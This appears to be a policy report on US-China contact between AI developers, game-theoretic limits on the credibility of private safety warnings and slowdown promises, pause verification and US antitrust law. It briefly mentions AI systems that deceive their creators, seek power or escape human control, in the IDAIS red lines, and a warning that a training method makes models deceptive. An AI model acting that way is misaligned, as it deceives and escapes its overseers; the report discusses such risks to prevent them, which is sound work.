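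The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) is a typical product of such talks. The committee, an American non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund convened four days of off-the-record discussion in Beijing in October 2025, the eighth round in a series. Each country supplied a convener, and there was no neutral one. The published text gives the agreed recommendations but not who argued for what.

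The delegates found that they meant different things by "safety". The Chinese word 安全 covers both safety and security, so an American who asks a Chinese company about safety may get an answer about protecting data. The delegates thought that compatible testing methods were a more realistic near-term aim for the two countries than uniform standards.

None of the eight American delegates worked for a frontier developer, and the Chinese delegates came mostly from universities, research institutes and trade associations. The delegates urged both countries to set up a high-level dialogue between "leading labs and AI safety experts" on how people might lose control of AI, so they presumably knew of no adequate dialogue already under way.

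### The Geneva meetings of 2023

In July and October 2023, scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, a Canadian developer, met representatives of Tsinghua University and other state-backed Chinese institutions in Geneva. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, convened the talks. The *Financial Times* revealed them in January 2024, and Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging with Chinese* (2024) summarises the newspaper's account.

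The participants discussed the risks of new AI technology, including misinformation and threats to social cohesion, and how to encourage investment in safety research. They hoped to find a scientific way to develop more advanced AI safely. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* reported that governments knew about the meetings. An anonymous negotiator said that the White House and British and Chinese officials supported the talks.

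The talks reportedly contributed to the UN Security Council's meeting on AI in July 2023 and to Britain's AI summit that November. The October meeting came too late to influence the Security Council's. The claim about the summit is hard to check, because nobody appears to have traced any proposal made there to the Geneva talks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Tsinghua declined to comment.

Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent did not take part. Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not attend. The meetings therefore connected North American developers with Chinese academics, who could explain Chinese research and perhaps pass a message to a company they knew, but could not fix a flaw in Baidu's model or promise that Tencent would delay releasing a model.

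### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Another series of meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), began the same year. It brings together mainly senior academics, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio from Canada and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the meetings took place in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025.

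Each meeting produced a public statement. In Beijing the scientists proposed red lines for AI development, which would rule out systems that can copy or improve themselves without human help, seek power or deceive their creators. The Venice statement, which the magazine Noema printed as *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, would require developers to show their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross those lines. It also suggested that countries could deny market access to developers that ignore global standards. The Shanghai meeting dealt with misalignment.

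Academics can be franker than company staff because they have no product to protect. But the statements mostly consist of recommendations for developers and governments, and few of the signatories could carry them out. The statements do have an advantage over the Geneva talks because anyone can read the conclusions and see who endorsed them.

### Contact in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented recent encounter went badly. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic representatives attended a closed track-two meeting in Singapore hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Someone from a Chinese think tank pressed them for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Keegan reports in *China seeking access to Anthropic’s Mythos model* that Anthropic was then sharing the model with only a short list of companies and government agencies because of its cybersecurity capabilities.

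Anthropic refused a Chinese request for one of its AI models. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, citing a *New York Times* report, describes alarm at the White House National Security Council. American officials told the *Times* that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request.

China had a legitimate reason to ask, since its banks also need to find flaws in their software before attackers do. But an attacker would want Mythos just as much, and Anthropic had no way to tell how China would use it, so the refusal was sensible. The incident also showed how little protection confidentiality offers. Newspapers reported the conversation about a month after the closed meeting where it took place, and other companies may now hesitate before sending staff to such events.

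Contact continued through intermediaries. In October 2026, a delegation from Concordia AI, a safety group in Beijing, visited OpenAI's headquarters and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026) draws on Politico's report of the trip. Concordia also met technology companies in New York and Washington, and Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted. Anthropic did not respond to questions.

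Kwan Yee Ng, who oversees Concordia's international work, said that American researchers especially wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks. Concordia is well connected and can give American developers an informed opinion on both questions, but it is an observer and cannot make promises for DeepSeek or Moonshot AI.

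Companies from the two countries have worked together directly on less sensitive matters, such as security standards, which can be developed in public without anyone admitting a fault. In September 2024, as GZERO Media reported, Ant Group, Tencent and Baidu joined Microsoft, Google and Meta in developing such standards for large language models through the World Digital Technology Academy, a group in Geneva. The standards addressed problems such as data leaks and model tampering.

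No public account appears to show that, in 2025 or 2026, an American and a Chinese frontier developer exchanged a warning, an unpublished test result or a plan to delay a model. Researchers may share such information through friends, as they do within the United States. They can also learn from each other without talking. Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark of Anthropic said the results resembled his company's. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) takes this as evidence that both countries now recognise these risks.

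### The effect of official talks

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Singer, who convenes track-two dialogues himself, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls on chips. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* gives a similar account and adds that the Americans raised the possibility that China would misuse AI. Unofficial contact continued, and DefenseScoop (2024) reported on a track-two meeting in Thailand around the same time.

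At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to start a new round of official talks (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that chip controls were not discussed and that Beijing had not yet accepted the idea. China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI, evidently not counting the 2024 talks.

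Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington. Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, while Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*).

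Official talks probably made it easier for the companies to defend some contact. In May OpenAI said it would support a global AI body that included China, according to The Star's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI governance body with US, China* (2026). Two days after Bessent's proposal, an OpenAI executive called communication between the countries a "starting place" (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China*). Concordia visited OpenAI the following month, though nobody has said the official talks led to the visit.

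Official diplomacy also drew the companies into disputes between the governments. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that China publicly criticised Anthropic in August while setting out its terms for the talks. China criticised the company again on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier, this time in response to his call for the United States to curb China's AI capabilities, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

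Chinese companies were becoming more cautious too. In July, advisers to the US Congress made their commission's first trip to China in seven years, but leading technology companies would not meet them. *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) quotes analysts who saw the refusals as part of Beijing's increasingly selective approach. The commission studies China as a security problem, so the companies might have been more willing to meet engineers.

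### Obstacles that American companies do not face among themselves

Export controls make it hard for Chinese developers to trust American warnings. A company that cannot buy the best chips may suspect that its competitors talk about danger to keep it behind. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in a personal blog post in September that everyone should have cheap, open access to the most advanced AI and that "I don't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do that." Zhang (2026) reports in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* that the post went viral. The post does not establish DeepSeek's policy, but American safety staff would have to overcome this kind of distrust.

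Singer rejects "chips for safety" deals, in which the US would ease the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Developers could not make such a deal anyway, because the US government sets the controls.

Each side also has reason to fear that the other is collecting intelligence. Chow reports that former American officials favour safety talks partly because they give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument makes sense in Washington, but a Chinese participant could reasonably conclude from it that the Americans have come to spy. Singer suggests that the two countries could discuss how to organise red teams (groups that try to make a model misbehave), but should not reveal the prompts they use to extract sensitive data or share specialised biological knowledge. These limits would exclude much of the detail that makes a warning about a particular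 flaw useful.

Anthropic's lawyers would also find it difficult to approve a friendly technical exchange with a company that Anthropic has accused of distillation.

Because the Chinese government has influence over Chinese companies, an American developer must assume that anything it shares with them could reach that government. Chinese developers may likewise assume that what they share with American companies could reach the US government, because OpenAI has called for government researchers to test the most advanced American models in a classified setting.

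If information leaks, an American and a Chinese company have no shared courts to settle the dispute, as two American companies would. The American company would find it much harder to enforce a promise of secrecy in China than at home, and the Chinese company might expect little sympathy from an American jury. The practical approach is to share only information that would do little damage if the recipient misused it.

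American politics also discourages contact. Maxwell reports that the Trump administration was considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, and that two Republican lawmakers had begun investigating it. A developer that openly consulted a Chinese competitor might also face questions.

### The case for talking anyway

Participants in track-two dialogues argue that unofficial contact is most useful where official contact is weakest. The delegates at the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations dialogue called official engagement on the digital economy "inadequate, inconsistent, and politically constrained" and said track two was often the only forum that worked. R. David Edelman, who spent seven years in one such dialogue on AI and national security, makes a similar case for sustained contact in a conversation with Hass (2026), in *From Geneva*. After a dangerous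 incident, people who already know one another can at least find out quickly what the other side thinks happened.

Participants tend to value their own meetings. The argument also leaves out how much unofficial talks depend on governments, which can refuse visas or discourage companies from attending. The 2023 meetings reportedly had support from three governments. Track two probably works best when governments are willing to let others talk but are not ready to talk themselves.

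Private talks can still be useful after official talks begin. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither government has an institution with both the ability to test models and authority over national security. Developers know how to test models, and Singer wants the US government to draw on their knowledge while keeping their commercial interests in mind. Experts who have already compared testing methods in private could save officials from repeating the misunderstanding of 2024.

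The best evidence that international contact has had any effect comes from China's institutions. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Prominent Chinese figures attended Britain's 2023 summit and signed a global statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which helped make AI safety a respectable policy concern in China. But the summit and the statement were public, and a small group of Chinese scientists had been worried about AI safety since the late 2010s. Private talks may have helped earlier on, but nobody has shown that they did.

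The 2025 delegates also recommended official talks on AI safety, and seven months later the governments agreed to hold them. Mythos is a more likely reason for the agreement, since it alarmed banks and governments in the weeks before the Beijing summit. Geopolitechs credits it with making AI safety more important in relations between the two countries.

The only public accounts of the 2023 Geneva meetings and Concordia's briefings come from people who were there. They can reliably say who attended and what they discussed, but they are poorly placed to judge whether a company later behaved differently. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found Chinese technology and policy communities sceptical of a slowdown but not completely opposed, so American developers might find someone willing to discuss one. More than a year after the Beijing delegates called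 for leading developers to hold talks on loss of control, no American or Chinese company appears to have announced any.

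## Why private warnings and promises may not be believed

A company may doubt a competitor's private warning or promise because the competitor could gain from a false one. If one developer tells another that a promising training method makes models deceptive, the warning may be true, but the sender would also benefit if a false warning led its competitor to drop a useful method. A private promise to slow down raises a similar doubt, because a company that intends to keep racing gains if its rival believes the promise and slows down.

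### Warnings as cheap talk

Game theorists use the term cheap talk for messages that the sender loses nothing by sending, that bind nobody and that the receiver cannot check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model. A sender knows how dangerous something is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The receiver knows only that every value is equally likely. After hearing the message, the receiver chooses a level of caution on the same scale and wants it to match the true risk. The sender wants the level of caution to be higher than the true risk by a fixed amount *b*, called the bias.

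Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a common version, in which *r* is the true risk and *a* is the receiver's caution:

receiver's payoff = −(*r* − *a*)²

sender's payoff = −(*r* + *b* − *a*)²

Honest reporting of exact numbers cannot last in this game. If the receiver believed the reports, a sender with a bias of 0.1 would report a risk of 0.5 as 0.6. The receiver would learn to subtract 0.1, the sender would start reporting 0.7, and soon the reports would carry no information about the risk.

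A vaguer message can still be credible, because the only way to exaggerate is to make a large jump. Suppose the sender can say only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at *x*. A receiver who hears "low" chooses the middle of the lower range, *x*/2. One who hears "high" chooses (1 + *x*)/2. A sender whose risk is exactly *x* must like both responses equally, or senders near the line would lie. Its ideal, *x* + *b*, therefore has to be halfway between them:

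*x* + *b* = ½ × [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2], which gives *x* = ½ − 2*b*

The line is above zero only if *b* is below 1/4. With a larger bias, the sender would say "high" whatever the risk, so the receiver would ignore the message. With *b* = 0.1, the line is at 0.3, and the sender can credibly say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". The receiver responds with caution of 0.15 or 0.65. A sender who knows that the risk is 0.2 would like caution of 0.3, but 0.15 is closer to that than 0.65, so it truthfully says "below 0.3".

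Even this crude message reduces the receiver's average squared error by 63 percent compared with hearing nothing. But the sender sends the same warning for a risk of 0.35 as for a risk of 0.95, so the receiver cannot tell moderate dangers from extreme ones. A smaller bias helps only somewhat. With *b* = 0.05, the sender has three credible messages, divided at about 0.13 and 0.47, and the most alarming one still covers more than half the scale.

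A developer describing its own model may want others to worry less than they should, which reverses the result. With a bias of the same size, the developer can credibly say only whether the risk is above or below 0.7, so its reassurance could describe anything from a harmless model to a fairly dangerous one.

The limit of 1/4 applies to a single message. *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) showed that a long conversation can do better when the bias is between 1/8 and about 0.35, and that two rounds are enough to get the best result for smaller biases. This is a reason to prefer standing contacts between safety teams, who can question each other, over one-off notices. But conversation does not guarantee belief. According to lecture notes from Columbia University, games of this kind have several possible outcomes, which differ in the number of distinct messages, up to some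 maximum, and one of them is always that the receiver ignores everything.

Nobody has measured the bias between real AI companies, and it surely varies by subject. Two developers that would both suffer from a disaster have largely the same interest in preventing it. Their interests diverge more if a warning would make the recipient postpone a profitable product. The MIT notes add that when interests are completely opposed, talk benefits neither side.

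### Warnings that a competitor can check

Recipients can test many of the warnings that developers might send each other, so these warnings are not cheap talk. An engineer who receives a jailbreak, for example, can quickly try it on her own company's model. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one extreme and, at the other, communication in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Sharing a working jailbreak is close to the latter, but a claim about a dangerous ability in an unreleased model is close to cheap talk unless the sender lets somebody test the model.

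Attaching evidence therefore makes a warning more believable, but it also gives away more of the trade secrets that company lawyers want to protect.

Even a warning that everyone believes can lead a rival to speed up its research. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds proof of a dangerous capability. Its warning establishes the danger without directly revealing the laboratory's progress. But advanced laboratories make such findings more often, so the warning makes a rival think the laboratory is more likely to be advanced. If the rival thinks it is falling behind but can still catch up, it may speed up. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they withhold warnings more often.

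Ding illustrates the model with invented numbers. When a warning is worth 4 units to the sender, among laboratories with a dangerous finding, 18 percent of the advanced ones and 28 percent of the others report it. The rival speeds up after 61 percent of warnings, but the accident risk still falls slightly because outsiders can prepare. If outside rewards raise the value to 7 units, more laboratories report, but the rival speeds up after every warning and the accident risk rises. Without outside rewards, voluntary warnings always make an accident less likely in this model, because a laboratory that gains only from preventing accidents would not send a warning that did more harm than good.

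Ding then adds a confidential channel to the case with a value of 4 units. The share of public warnings that make the rival speed up falls from 61 to 8 percent, and the reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large. Ding's channel carries warnings to defenders, such as people who maintain vulnerable software, and hides them from the rival, so this result may not apply to the Frontier Model Forum's exchange, which delivers warnings to rivals. The exchange can keep warnings from attackers and the public, but it can't stop another member from guessing the sender's progress. If outside defenders can fix a danger, a company that fears such guesses might do better to warn them directly.

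There is some evidence that developers react to news of each other's progress. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. That was a mathematical contest, so it does not show that a safety warning would have the same effect.

### Promises to slow down

Whether promises can help depends on what each company would do if it expected the other to keep its promise. The table gives company A's payoffs in two simple games. Company B's are the same with the roles reversed.

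| Company A's choice | Assurance game, B is cautious | Assurance game, B races | Prisoner's dilemma, B is cautious | Prisoner's dilemma, B races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

In the assurance game, each company prefers caution if the other is cautious. Company A should be cautious if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to be cautious. A promise from B can help by raising A's confidence above that level, and B has no reason to break the promise if it expects A to be cautious too.

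In the prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the companies play only once, both can promise caution, understand each other perfectly and still race.

The economist Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that talk might fail even in the assurance game. Company B wants A to be cautious whatever B intends to do. If B is cautious, it gets 4 when A is also cautious and 0 when A races. If B races, it gets 3 when A is cautious and 1 when A also races. B would therefore promise caution either way, so A learns nothing from the promise. The objection is strong when the message comes from a stranger, but weaker when the two companies already expect to cooperate and only need to settle when to start or what counts as caution.

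Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) examines when AI development resembles each game. In their model, two companies advance a technology that might cause a disaster and end both companies' profits. When the risk is small compared with the profit from further progress, a company keeps going whatever its rival does. When the risk is large, it wants to stop if its rival stops.

Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei described the second situation at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Hassabis was asked if he would support a pause that every competitor joined, and said, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve. Their answers are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of what either would do, because an executive who planned to race would have had good reason to say the same.

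Fudenberg and Koh also study trust, meaning each company's estimate of the chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. When trust is low, every outcome of their model ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, the companies may either stop immediately or race to the end. A promise could be most useful in this second case, because it might lead both companies towards stopping.

### The repeated dilemma

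Frontier developers interact repeatedly, which can make cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma. Let *T* be the payoff from racing while the other company is cautious, *R* the payoff when both are cautious, and *P* the payoff when both race. Each company gives the next period a weight of *d*, between 0 and 1. If a company cheats, its rival detects this with probability *q* and then races forever. For now, assume that nobody accuses an honest company of cheating.

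A company that cheats once gains *T* − *R* immediately. If its rival catches it, it loses *R* − *P* in every later period. Those losses are worth *d*/(1 − *d*) times *R* − *P* today. Caution therefore holds if

*dq*(*R* − *P*) ≥ (1 − *d*)(*T* − *R*)

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *d* = 0.8, the left side is 1.6*q* and the right side is 0.4. The chance of detection must be at least 0.25. This is perhaps surprisingly low, since a cheat could expect to escape three times out of four. Being caught is expensive enough to make up for that, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions:

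| Situation | Lowest chance of detection that sustains caution |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.25 |
| Honest companies face a 5 percent chance of a false accusation each period | 0.35 |
| A larger gain from cheating (*T* = 9) | 0.75 |
| Less weight on the future (*d* = 0.5) | 1 |
| A very large gain from cheating (*T* = 12) | No level is enough |

The last three rows matter most for AI. The weight on the next period should include the chance that the race is still undecided by then. A company that thinks one breakthrough could soon settle the race has little reason to fear later retaliation, and that breakthrough would also make *T* very large. The incentive to cheat could therefore become strongest when caution is most needed.

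False accusations do more damage than the table suggests. If the chance of a false accusation is 5 percent per period, permanent retaliation would end cooperation between two honest companies after 20 periods on average. Cooperation would survive mistakes better under a milder punishment, but that punishment would also deter cheating less. The threat of permanent retaliation is also hard to believe, because the company that retaliates gets *P* instead of *R* too. Both companies would be better off forgiving each other, so a company considering cheating may expect to be forgiven.

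Talk alone does not raise *q*, because a false promise sounds like a sincere one and a monthly call between chief executives doesn't show either of them what is happening in the other's data centres. When detection is already good enough to support cooperation, talk can help companies choose it over mutual racing, which always remains a possible outcome. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) cites experiments by Dvorak and Fehrler on repeated dilemmas, in which one conversation before play was enough to produce high and stable cooperation and further talk added little. Players in those experiments could see exactly what their partners had done, whereas AI companies don't have such a clear view of each other.

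Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study this difficulty in a model where companies can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. If AI models stay hidden inside a company until release, a rival notices cheating only after a delay. A longer delay lets the cheating company build a larger lead and makes it harder to keep both companies to a safe pace. However, their earlier paper finds that when companies can quickly see that a rival has stopped, each may prefer to wait and stop second. Improving detection can therefore make an early stop less likely at first, although very fast detection restores the early stop.

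### When knowing a rival's capabilities adds danger

Learning whether a rival has kept its promise is different from learning how advanced its AI is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that knowledge of capabilities can make a race more dangerous.

In their model, each team has an AI-building capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first powerful AI, so safety slows a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams also have a level of enmity, *e*. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

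Suppose two teams compete, with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose complete safety and the risk of disaster is zero. If each knows only its own capability, the risk is 33 percent. If each knows both capabilities, the risk rises to 42 percent, because a team that sees a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead, though one with a comfortable lead can be careful. With full knowledge, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90 percent chance of disaster.

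This ranking can change when teams are less hostile. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 0.5, the risk is 67 percent under full knowledge and 78 percent under private knowledge. Complete ignorance is still safest, at 50 percent, but a real company can hardly avoid learning something about its own models.

The high danger of close races depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Even a tiny sacrifice of safety can then turn certain defeat into certain victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. They added a measure of "decisiveness", *m*, which determines how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. For two states with scores *k*₁ and *k*₂,

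chance that state 1 wins = *e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂))

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 percent chance of winning if *m* is 1 and a 99 percent chance if *m* is 50. Cutting safety to gain that lead therefore makes little sense when *m* is 1 but a great deal of sense when it is 50.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness was high. In their plotted example, with strong enmity, the threshold was *m* = 6. Below this threshold, the benefit of discovering that one state was far behind outweighed the danger of discovering that the two were close.

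Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with historical cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American officials already believed they were behind and responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. An honest disclosure might have prevented much of this build-up. Sputnik, by contrast, pushed the United States to hurry because it proved that the Soviet Union was ahead in a close race. These cases make the mechanisms easier to understand, but they do not test the model because they were chosen to illustrate it.

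The right value of *m* for frontier AI is unclear. If several companies can sell similar models, a lead of a few weeks may not matter much. If the first company to automate its research could pull far ahead of the others, decisiveness would be very high. The companies have warned about such automation, which suggests that they take the second possibility seriously.

In both models, each side chooses its safety level once, without making an agreement or observing what the other does. The models therefore give companies reason to be careful about sharing detailed rankings of unreleased AI models. They give little reason to withhold a jailbreak that a rival can fix, and no reason to hide evidence that a company is keeping a promise.

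### What can make a message credible

Reputation is the most obvious protection against lying. If a company sends false alarms, its competitors will ignore its next warning. But this works only if they eventually discover the truth. They can soon tell whether a reported jailbreak works, but a competitor that cancels a planned model after being warned it would be dangerous may never learn whether the warning was true. Reputation also matters less to a company that expects to win the race soon.

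If a safety team has sent 20 accurate warnings about flaws, its counterpart at another developer has some reason to trust the 21st. Those warnings are weaker evidence that the team's company would honestly report a delay in its next model, because the people who find jailbreaks do not control the training schedule and may not know it.

A large training run needs many employees, which makes a lie about it harder to sustain. If 50 people know about a secret run and each independently has a 2 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that somebody does is 64 percent, well above the 25 percent required in the original example. With ten people, it falls to 18 percent. These figures are generous because they assume independence, and one well-publicised dismissal can frighten everyone at once. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed say this has happened there. Protecting people who report broken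 promises could therefore also help competitors trust the company.

A public sacrifice can be more convincing than any private message, but only if it is harder on some senders than on others. Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* distinguishes signals of this kind from spending that burdens every sender equally. A delay can be such a signal because it is harder on a company that wants to race than on one that already prefers caution. Amodei's six-week delay of pretraining has some value as such a signal, but a company might also delay for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of chips. Lifland wants a much larger gesture, a pause in American AI research and development, partly to convince China that the United States is serious about an agreement.

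### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

OpenAI made an unusually strong promise to its competitors in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements.

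OpenAI's promise to help the leading developer addresses the right problem, since a company that does so no longer gives the leader a reason to cut back on safety. The promise was also public, so OpenAI could not quietly deny having made it. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the promise as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

A competitor could not have relied on OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and help it instead. OpenAI did not say who would decide whether a project was safety-conscious or how to estimate its chance of success. It could always say that a rival was less careful than it appeared, or that its own model was ahead. The promise also did not cover third companies. If OpenAI stopped to help Anthropic while Google kept racing, Anthropic would still face pressure to hurry. OpenAI does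 not appear to have applied the promise to any rival.

The status of OpenAI's promise became less clear in 2026. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April, does not repeat it. Altman expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could include a joint pause, but it does not commit OpenAI to stop competing or to help a rival build AGI first. Euronews (2026) reported the next day that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

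OpenAI's newer principles left the promise out, but the charter was still on its website in June with the original clause in it. Altman had written in April that the company would be transparent about when, how and why its principles changed. Saying plainly whether the clause still applied would have been a good first step. In its November essay on limits to superintelligence, OpenAI wrote that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. This does not formally contradict the charter, but it makes the old promise harder to believe, because stopping to help the leading project would reduce competition.

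### What outsiders could verify about a pause

Verification can give a rival reason to believe some promises. It works best when the promise concerns something observable, such as a training run above a certain size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a direct ban on dangerous development as currently intractable because the dangers are too poorly understood. It instead proposes checking that nobody is using AI chips for large training runs. Inspectors could first exclude computers too weak for such a run, then concentrate on the rest.

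Inspectors would also have to look for data centres that a company had not declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using satellite images, supplier records, cameras and visits to suspect sites. It warns that developers are getting better at spreading training across many smaller sites, which are harder to find.

Evaluators working inside a company could check much more. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists commitments they might verify, including limits on training, releases and the internal use of AI to speed up AI research. They would need access to internal systems and records, and to the staff who carry out the commitments.

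| Promise | What could support it | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| No large training run at known sites | Records of chip use, cameras and interviews with staff | Whether smaller experiments are preparing the next run |
| No hidden data centre | Satellite images, supplier records and inspections | Training spread across many small sites |
| Less use of AI to speed up AI research | Internal records and interviews with researchers | Ideas that researchers develop outside the recorded systems |
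| No release of a new model | Public products and customer accounts | How capable the company's internal models have become |
| Extra time for safety work | Staff assignments and computing budgets | Whether the work makes the model safer |

A promise not to start pretraining is easier to check than a promise to slow progress in general. A company could keep its largest run on hold and still improve an existing model through reinforcement learning, or buy more chips during the pause and train faster afterward. Evaluators could detect some of this, but the companies would first have to agree on whether it counted as cheating.

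It is also hard to verify that a delay was a real sacrifice. Evaluators inside Anthropic could confirm that no pretraining run began in November. To show that the company would otherwise have started one, they would need earlier schedules, chip reservations and perhaps evidence that the training data was ready. Even then, they could not be sure why its leaders waited.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Unlike a rival's inspector, an independent evaluator can confirm to the rival that a company kept within a limit without revealing how its model works. The rival does not get a detailed picture of the company's capabilities, which avoids much of the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Felstead lists an agreed pause after a safety threshold is breached as a possible form of collaboration, and such a pause would need similar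 checks.

The evaluators would have to be free to report a broken promise to the other companies promptly. If they could report only once a quarter, a cheating company might gain three months before anyone responded. With American developers as closely matched as Amodei describes, a warning that late could come after the company had taken the lead.

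## What competition law permits

In the United States, an agreement between rival developers to slow down might be illegal even if independent evaluators confirmed that everyone was keeping it. The main obstacle is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts have long read the law as banning only unreasonable restraints.

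Section 1 applies only if there is an agreement. If Google delays a model on its own initiative and OpenAI responds by delaying one too, neither has broken the law. If they first agree to delay, they may have broken it, even if the agreement is unwritten. Felstead notes that courts have refused to find a violation merely because companies in a concentrated market react to each other.

### Per se illegality and the rule of reason

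Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output as illegal per se, which means they presume the agreement is harmful and do not consider justifications. If two AI companies agreed on a minimum price for their safest models to pay for more testing, that purpose would probably not help them in court.

Judges assess most other agreements under the rule of reason, which means examining their effects in detail. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then show that it also benefits competition, such as by producing a better product. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

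Safety arguments have a poor record even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to careless work and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and the association was in effect arguing that competition itself was unreasonable. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. One antitrust expert consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought the case arguably prevents courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition at all.

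Companies would do better to argue that safety is part of a product's quality. A model that does not break into other people's computers is a better model, so sharing a test that detects such behaviour could benefit competition. This argument is weaker if the companies also agree to keep a model off the market.

### From a shared flaw to an agreed delay

Telling a competitor about a flaw is the easiest form of cooperation to defend. If Anthropic sends OpenAI a jailbreak that works on both companies' models, OpenAI can fix its model and customers get a safer product. Neither company has agreed to charge more or sell less. The legal risk rises if they also agree on how to respond. An agreement not to sell to a suspicious reseller could look like a group boycott, and an agreement not to release new models until both companies have fixed the flaw would restrict output.

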